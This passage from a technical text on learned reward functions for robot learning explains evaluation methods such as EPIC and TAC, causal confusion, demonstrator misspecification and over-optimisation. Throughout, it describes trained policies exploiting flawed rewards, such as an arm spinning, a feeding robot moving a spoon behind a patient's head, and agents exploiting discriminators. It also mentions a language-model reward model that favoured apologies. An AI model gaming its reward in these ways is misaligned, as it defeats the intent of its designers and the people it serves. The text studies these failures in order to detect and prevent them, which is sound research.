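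Liu and colleagues tested how much the labels mattered by training the same 27-billion-parameter network on elapsed time. Agreement fell to 58.5%, and the average error rose from 9.8 to 24.6 points. This version could learn only from successful recordings, so the drop reflects the lack of failed recordings as well as the time labels.

In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) recorded a real robot making mistakes and correcting them. Their dataset, ReSTEP, has 3,156 episodes of handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles, with labels for each stage and for the frames where something goes wrong.

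Within a stage, progress normally rises at a steady rate $\alpha$ per frame. During an error that lasts $L$ frames and begins at progress $v$, it falls by

$$\beta=\min\left(\alpha,\frac{v}{L}\right)$$

per frame, and then rises more steeply so that it still reaches the right value at the end of the stage. Suppose a stage takes progress from 0.25 to 0.50 over 100 frames, or 0.0025 per frame, and an error starts at frame 40 and lasts 20 frames. Progress falls from 0.35 to 0.30 and then climbs by 0.005 per frame to 0.50. The fall depends on how long the error lasts, not on how much work it undoes, so an empty grasp costs as much as a dropped bottle if both last equally long.

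The accompanying model, REMORA, keeps a memory of earlier images because two stages can look alike. It outputs probabilities for different levels of progress and chooses the likely level closest to its previous estimate. Averaging would be misleading if an image fit both 0.2 and 0.8, because the result, 0.5, would fit neither. REMORA was more accurate than an earlier stage-based model, SARM, on both tasks. However, it learns specific tasks from labelled examples and can't estimate progress on a new task from a one-sentence description. Every ReSTEP episode ends in success, and the 1,953 parcel episodes contain only 18 labelled errors, so the dataset is more informative about recovery with bottles than about errors in general.

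### The work that remains

People still have to prepare the data. Liang and colleagues found that operators sometimes leave the camera running after the task is done, which makes the elapsed-time labels wrong. They watched ten recordings from each source to find where the task ended.

Labelling failures takes the most judgement. A person can recognise an unstable grasp that neither elapsed time nor a simulator's variables would show, but scoring every frame is slow and people disagree. In their survey of progress rewards, Zhang and colleagues describe common compromises, such as having people mark only the key moments or correct a model's proposed labels. They warn that spot checks can miss systematic errors, and that a reward model inherits the biases of any model that labels its data.

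The instruction needs care too. For ReWiND, a language model wrote five to ten alternative instructions for each task demonstrated in the robot's own workspace. Without these, the average correlation between reward and time across different wordings fell from 0.74 to 0.52. But rewording an instruction doesn't add requirements the user left out, so an attempt at "put the cup on the shelf" that ends with the cup on its side among broken glasses could still deserve a full score for following the instruction.

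## Testing a learned reward and finding where it fails

A learned reward can score recorded attempts almost perfectly and still train a robot to do something useless, because training produces new behaviour that the recordings don't cover. Engineers therefore need several kinds of test.

### Five tests, roughly from cheap to expensive

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Score successes, failures and near misses that the model didn't train on | Which kinds of failure the reward accepts | Errors on behaviour nobody recorded |
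| 2. Compare the reward with a trusted reward or a person's ranking | Whether it puts mediocre and bad behaviour in the right order too | Errors in situations left out of the comparison |
| 3. Freeze the reward and train a new policy on it | Whether an agent can exploit it | Errors that make no difference in this environment |
| 4. Change the environment and train again | Whether the reward describes the task or just one setting | Changes nobody thought to try |
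| 5. Have people watch the highest-scoring attempts | Bad behaviour that no other measure covers | Things people can't see, such as force |

The first test depends most on near misses, such as a cup lying on its side on the shelf or the wrong cup standing upright. Reporting each kind separately helps, because an average can look good when the hard cases are rare or missing, as with the 98%-accurate hand-sign reward.

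The third test should use a new policy. In a simulated maze, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, 2020) trained two versions of AIRL, a method that learns a reward and a policy together. The policies learned alongside the rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as one trained on the true reward (−5.2). New policies trained on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7, so the rewards were good enough to guide the original policies but not to train new ones.

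If the new policy does badly, the problem may lie in the reward or in the training. A simple check is to score both the new policy and a known good one with the learned reward. If the new policy scores higher, the problem is in the reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) did this for a simulated running task in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. The good policy scored 816 and the new one 191, so the reward ranked them correctly and the problem was in the training.

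The fourth test finds mistakes that stay hidden while the best option is available. Suppose a person wants a cup put on the shelf, or on the table if the shelf is full, but never on the floor. If the learned reward ranks the floor above the table, the robot will appear to have learned the task while the shelf has room, but will put the cup on the floor when the shelf is full.

### Comparing two rewards with EPIC

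Subtracting one reward function from another is a poor way to compare them, because different numbers can favour exactly the same behaviour. Doubling every reward changes nothing that matters, and neither does potential-based shaping. Gleave and colleagues designed *EPIC* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore both. It has four steps:

1. Choose a set of transitions, which are moves from one state to the next, on which to compare the rewards. This is the *coverage distribution*.
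2. Remove any shaping from each reward $R$ by calculating

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

3. Calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the two results over the chosen transitions.
4. Convert it to a distance, $D=\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

The capital letters $S$, $A$ and $S'$ stand for randomly chosen states and actions, so the added terms are averages of the reward for moving on from $s'$, the reward for moving on from $s$, and the reward overall. When a potential changes the reward for a transition, it also changes these averages, and the two changes cancel. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

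Suppose a cup can be on the table or on the shelf, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and all four transitions are equally likely. A *result* reward gives 1 for every step that ends with the cup on the shelf. A *shaped* reward adds a potential of 1 for the shelf and 0 for the table. A *lifting* reward gives 1 only when the cup moves from the table to the shelf.

| Transition | Result | Shaped | Lifting | Result, shaping removed | Shaped, shaping removed | Lifting, shaping removed |
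|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table to table | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.275 |
| Table to shelf | 1 | 1.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| Shelf to table | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.225 |
| Shelf to shelf | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.225 |

For the shaped reward, moving from table to shelf comes to 1.9 + 0.9 × (−0.05) − 0.95 − 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.5. The result and shaped rewards look different, but the distance between them is 0. The lifting reward has a correlation of only 0.10 with the result reward, which gives a distance of 0.67. A recording of someone putting a cup on the shelf a single time fits all three rewards, but an agent trained on the lifting reward would keep taking the cup down to put it back up.

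Removing the shaping from the result reward only subtracted 0.5 from every value. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that removing shaping always shifts a reward by a constant if the reward depends only on the state the agent ends up in. For a success classifier, EPIC therefore depends only on the ordinary correlation between the classifier's scores and the true outcomes.

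In the maze, a learned reward's distance from the true reward predicted how well new policies would do, even after Gleave and colleagues moved the wall. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Reward | EPIC distance | Score, original maze | Score, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
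| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

These distances come from the transitions of an agent moving at random. To find out when the measure fails, the researchers wrote a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except that it is higher at a spot far from the goal. Random movement rarely reaches that spot, and an expert never has a reason to go there. The distance between the two rewards was 0.02 when measured on random movement and practically zero on the expert's, yet a policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4. On a mixture of the two, which covered more of the maze, the distance rose to 0.40.

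EPIC also needs a trusted reward for comparison, and outside a benchmark there usually isn't one. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards with each other, reasoning that a result several methods agree on is more likely to be right. Agreement is weaker evidence if the methods all used the same flawed recordings.

### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

A person who can't supply a true reward can often still put attempts in order. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC), which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measures how well a reward reproduces that order:

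$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

| Attempt | Person's rank | Total learned reward |
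|---|---|---|
| Sets the cup upright on the shelf | 1 | 9 |
| Leaves the cup on the table | 2 | 2 |
| Shelves the cup but knocks a glass off | 3 | 6 |
| Drops the cup | 4 | 1 |

Four attempts make six pairs, and five of them agree, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If dropping the cup also earned 2, that attempt would tie with leaving the cup on the table, and the score would be (4 − 1)/√(6 × 5) = 0.55. TAC counts all pairs equally, so the score would be the same if the one wrong pair were trivial. Here, though, a clumsy robot would learn from the mistake to sacrifice the glasses.

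The researchers proved that, for attempts of unlimited length, shaping doesn't affect the score if the attempts being compared have the same distribution of starting states. The attempts also need to be varied. In the Hungry Thirsty game, scores from 12 varied attempts correlated highly with scores from 1,200, though a kitchen task would probably need more than 12.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the TAC score helps people tune a reward. Eleven practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. One researcher acted as the expert and picked the better landing in 148 pairs of clips. Participants received 15 of these pairs. Whenever they changed a weight, they all got each clip's new total reward, and six also got the TAC score.

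The researchers then trained agents on each final reward. Agents landed on the pad 63% of the time with rewards from the TAC group and 20% of the time with rewards from the other group. The TAC group also reported about 30% less mental workload. With five or six people per group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain (the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points). Both groups had the numbers needed to work out the score, so the help seems to have come from having it calculated for them.

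Tuning remained tedious. Participants changed the weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it. The researchers therefore turned TAC into a training objective, Soft-TAC, which a program can maximise directly:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\tanh\big(\alpha(G_1-G_2)\big)\big]$$

$G_1$ and $G_2$ are the learned total rewards of two attempts, $y$ is 1 if the person preferred attempt 1 and −1 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the function levels off. The usual Bradley-Terry training has the largest gradient on the pairs that the reward gets most wrong. If the totals are 5 points apart in the wrong direction, the gradient with respect to that difference has magnitude 0.99 with Bradley-Terry but 0.0002 with Soft-TAC and $\alpha=1$. The smaller gradient is useful if the person made a mistake, but it could do harm if the label is correct and describes a rare event, such as the only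 clip in which the robot breaks something.

| Task | Measure | Soft-TAC | Bradley-Terry | Existing reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Reacher (simulated arm) | Score | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | Score | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7 (racing game) | Lap time | 270.7 s | 277.7 s | 276.0 s |

Only the racing result is statistically clear. In that experiment, each method learned a single weight, for progress along the track, from pairs that the researchers had labelled by lap time. Bradley-Terry training produced a weight of 0.5, and Soft-TAC produced a weight of 7. In Reacher and Hopper, agents trained on either learned reward performed far worse than one trained on the true reward.

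### Rewards that depend on the wrong cue

One reason for such gaps is *causal confusion*, in which a model relies on something that accompanies success without causing it. Tien and colleagues studied this under favorable conditions. For each of three simulated tasks, they generated 324 attempts, ranging from expert to random, and used the true reward to label all 52,326 pairs. They trained a network on these comparisons, tested it on 1,770 pairs from other attempts, and then trained a policy on the learned reward. The table compares that policy with one trained on the true reward.

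| Task | Test accuracy | Learned reward: new policy / good policy | Success: new policy / good policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | 10% / 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 277 / 124 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratch a patient's itch | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | 1% / 97% |

In every task the learned reward favoured the worse policy, so better training wouldn't have helped. The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the recordings, fast rotation was very slightly correlated with high reward, and spinning took the speed far beyond anything recorded. In the feeding task, nearly every recorded attempt brought the spoon to the mouth from the front, so moving it further towards the back of the head had usually been an improvement. The robot kept moving the spoon in that direction until it was behind the patient's head.

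When the researchers removed irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds, the reaching policy improved drastically. The feeding policy didn't, because the misleading input was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which any feeding reward needs. Removing relevant inputs made performance worse. When the learned reward had no data on where the food was, the robot trained with it brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward had those data.

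Scratching was harder still. The researchers tried more comparisons, larger networks and cleaner inputs, but none of these produced a policy that could scratch. Performance rose sharply once they added a hand-written input indicating whether the robot had just made a proper scratching motion. The network already had the positions and forces that define such a motion, but it hadn't learned to combine them.

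Test accuracy was a poor guide throughout, and in some cases a more accurate reward gave a worse policy. EPIC could also be misleading. By that measure, a larger reward network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on recorded behaviour (0.21 against 0.23), but further away on the behaviour that training produced (0.71 against 0.60).

### Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator

Methods that infer a reward from demonstrations need a model of how people act on what they want, and none of the three usual models fits real people exactly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) lists them: the demonstrator always acts optimally, chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability, or maximises reward while keeping their actions as random as possible.

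Suppose someone can leave a cup on the counter, two steps away, or carry it to the shelf, six steps away, and chooses the counter. Let the counter be worth 1. If the person discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, the shelf must be worth less than $1/0.9^4$, or about 1.5. If they are tired and discount by a factor of 0.7, it could be worth up to $1/0.7^4$, or about 4.2. A program that assumes 0.9 could conclude that the person hardly cares about the shelf.

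Researchers disagree about how much damage such errors do. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that any error in the assumed discount factor or the assumed effects of actions, however small, can lead to a reward that is nearly unrelated to the true one. This is because behaviour can't reveal whether a reward includes shaping. Shaping cancels only under the discount factor it was built with. Under a slightly different one it leaves a remainder, which a large enough potential can make arbitrarily large. An error in how consistently the demonstrator is assumed to choose does no harm, because it mostly rescales the reward.

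Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also found a disastrous worst case, but they consider it contrived. They proved that under a further condition the expected error in the reward's parameters $\theta$ is limited by the error in the model of the person:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\pi^*\Vert\tilde\pi)\big]$$

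Here $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred value, $\theta^*$ is the true one, and $D_{KL}$ measures how much the person's real behaviour $\pi^*$ differs from the assumed behaviour $\tilde\pi$. Halving that difference halves the limit. The constant $c$ measures the strength of the condition, which is roughly that as the reward for an outcome rises, no action becomes less likely and then more likely again. The condition holds for many natural biases but fails in a simple navigation problem.

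The experiments included Lunar Lander recordings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The inferred position of the landing pad was more accurate the closer the assumed behaviour was to what these people actually did. The same pattern appeared with simulated short-sightedness and overconfidence.

Both sides can be right, because Hong and colleagues inferred only one unknown number in each experiment, while Skalse and Abate allow any reward. A reward with a few sensible features is probably much safer than one represented by a large network. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results. *Human irrationality* (2021) offers some practical encouragement, because in many of its simulations, knowing the type of bias was enough to improve the inferred reward a lot, even when the assumed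 strength was wrong.

Asking the person to rank finished attempts might expose a wrong model when more demonstrations can't, because someone too tired to reach the shelf can still say the cup belongs there.

### Training beyond the data

Training can lead to *over-optimisation*, where the policy moves away from the recorded behaviour and its score under the learned reward keeps rising while its true performance levels off and then falls.

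The best-known early measurements come from language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised against imperfect reward models and scored the results with a stronger one that stood in for human judgement. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they found that the stronger model's scores eventually fell as optimisation continued. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) uses the gap between the two models' scores as a measure of over-optimisation.

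Reward models can still learn to reward the wrong features. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model for a language model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

An engineer can't rely on a drop in true performance to reveal a flaw in a learned reward. In *CriticHack*, the robots succeeded more often with training, but they also moved the wrong object more often. The reward model, Robometer, was good at distinguishing success from failure overall, which hid its weakness on this kind of failure.

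Suppose wrong-object attempts make up 2% of the test videos, and the reward model judges 20% of them correctly and 98% of the other videos correctly. Its overall accuracy is 96%. If training raises the share of wrong-object attempts to 30%, the model's accuracy falls to 75%.

### What helps

*Limiting drift* means penalising the agent for moving away from familiar behaviour. Language-model training usually does this with a penalty for differing from a reference model. Tien and colleagues tried something similar with simulated robots. They trained a discriminator to recognise behaviour unlike the recordings, froze it (GAIL's discriminator keeps training), and subtracted its output from the reward. None of the four penalty strengths they tried, from 0.01 to 10, helped. The agent found ways to exploit the discriminator too, and performance got even worse. Any such limit also makes it harder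 for the agent to discover a better method than its demonstrators used.

*Ensembles* are groups of reward models trained separately. A designer can give the agent the lowest of their scores as its reward. If three models score a cup lying on its side at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the agent earns 0.2. The 2025 survey describes ensembles as a practical way to reduce over-optimisation. They help when the models make different mistakes, but in the feeding task, models trained on the same recordings would probably all have favoured moving the spoon further back.

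*Updating the reward* during training worked well for VICE, whose classifier kept learning from the agent's own attempts, but it doesn't always work. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues took ten attempts from the newest policy, compared them with each other and with the older recordings, and trained the reward and the policy further. The policy still did badly, even though the reward continued to do well on test comparisons. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* instead gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations, which look different when the policy is exploiting the reward.

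Human review is most useful on the attempts with the highest learned scores, because training will reinforce those. Reviewers caught the unnatural gaits in the BIRD benchmark, but people can't see force, so they also need measurements that don't come from the reward. In *CriticHack*, for example, the simulator recorded which object had moved.

None of these remedies has as much support in Tien and colleagues' experiments as choosing better inputs, which takes knowledge of the task.

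### Is a written reward easier to check?

One could object that a written reward avoids much of this trouble because anyone can read it, and reading does catch some mistakes. An engineer would probably notice a bonus for spinning, or a feeding reward that uses the signed distance to the mouth instead of its absolute value. A missing penalty for breaking things is also easier to spot in a list of terms than in a network. A short calculation from a written formula can also show that crashing halfway earns more than staying parked.

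Reading a reward function is a much less reliable way to predict what an agent will do with its terms over hundreds of steps. In a 2025 study, Muslimani and colleagues gave 11 practitioners an expert's ranking of attempts at Hungry Thirsty, along with pairs of written rewards made up of four numbers each, and asked which reward in each pair would suit the expert. From the rewards alone, the practitioners picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and more than half did no better than chance. With the TAC score, they were right 93% of the time. One participant found it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess" what would happen. The researchers had deliberately included rewards that rank single states plausibly but mislead over time, so an average pair might be easier to judge.

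Engineers can also partly inspect a learned reward. Tien and colleagues calculated how much a small change in each input would change the reward at every moment of an attempt. For the feeding robot, the reward kept rising as the spoon moved back past the mouth, where a correct reward would have started to fall. An engineer who checked this before training could have found the mistake, but only if they had a recording of a spoon behind someone's head or thought to make one.
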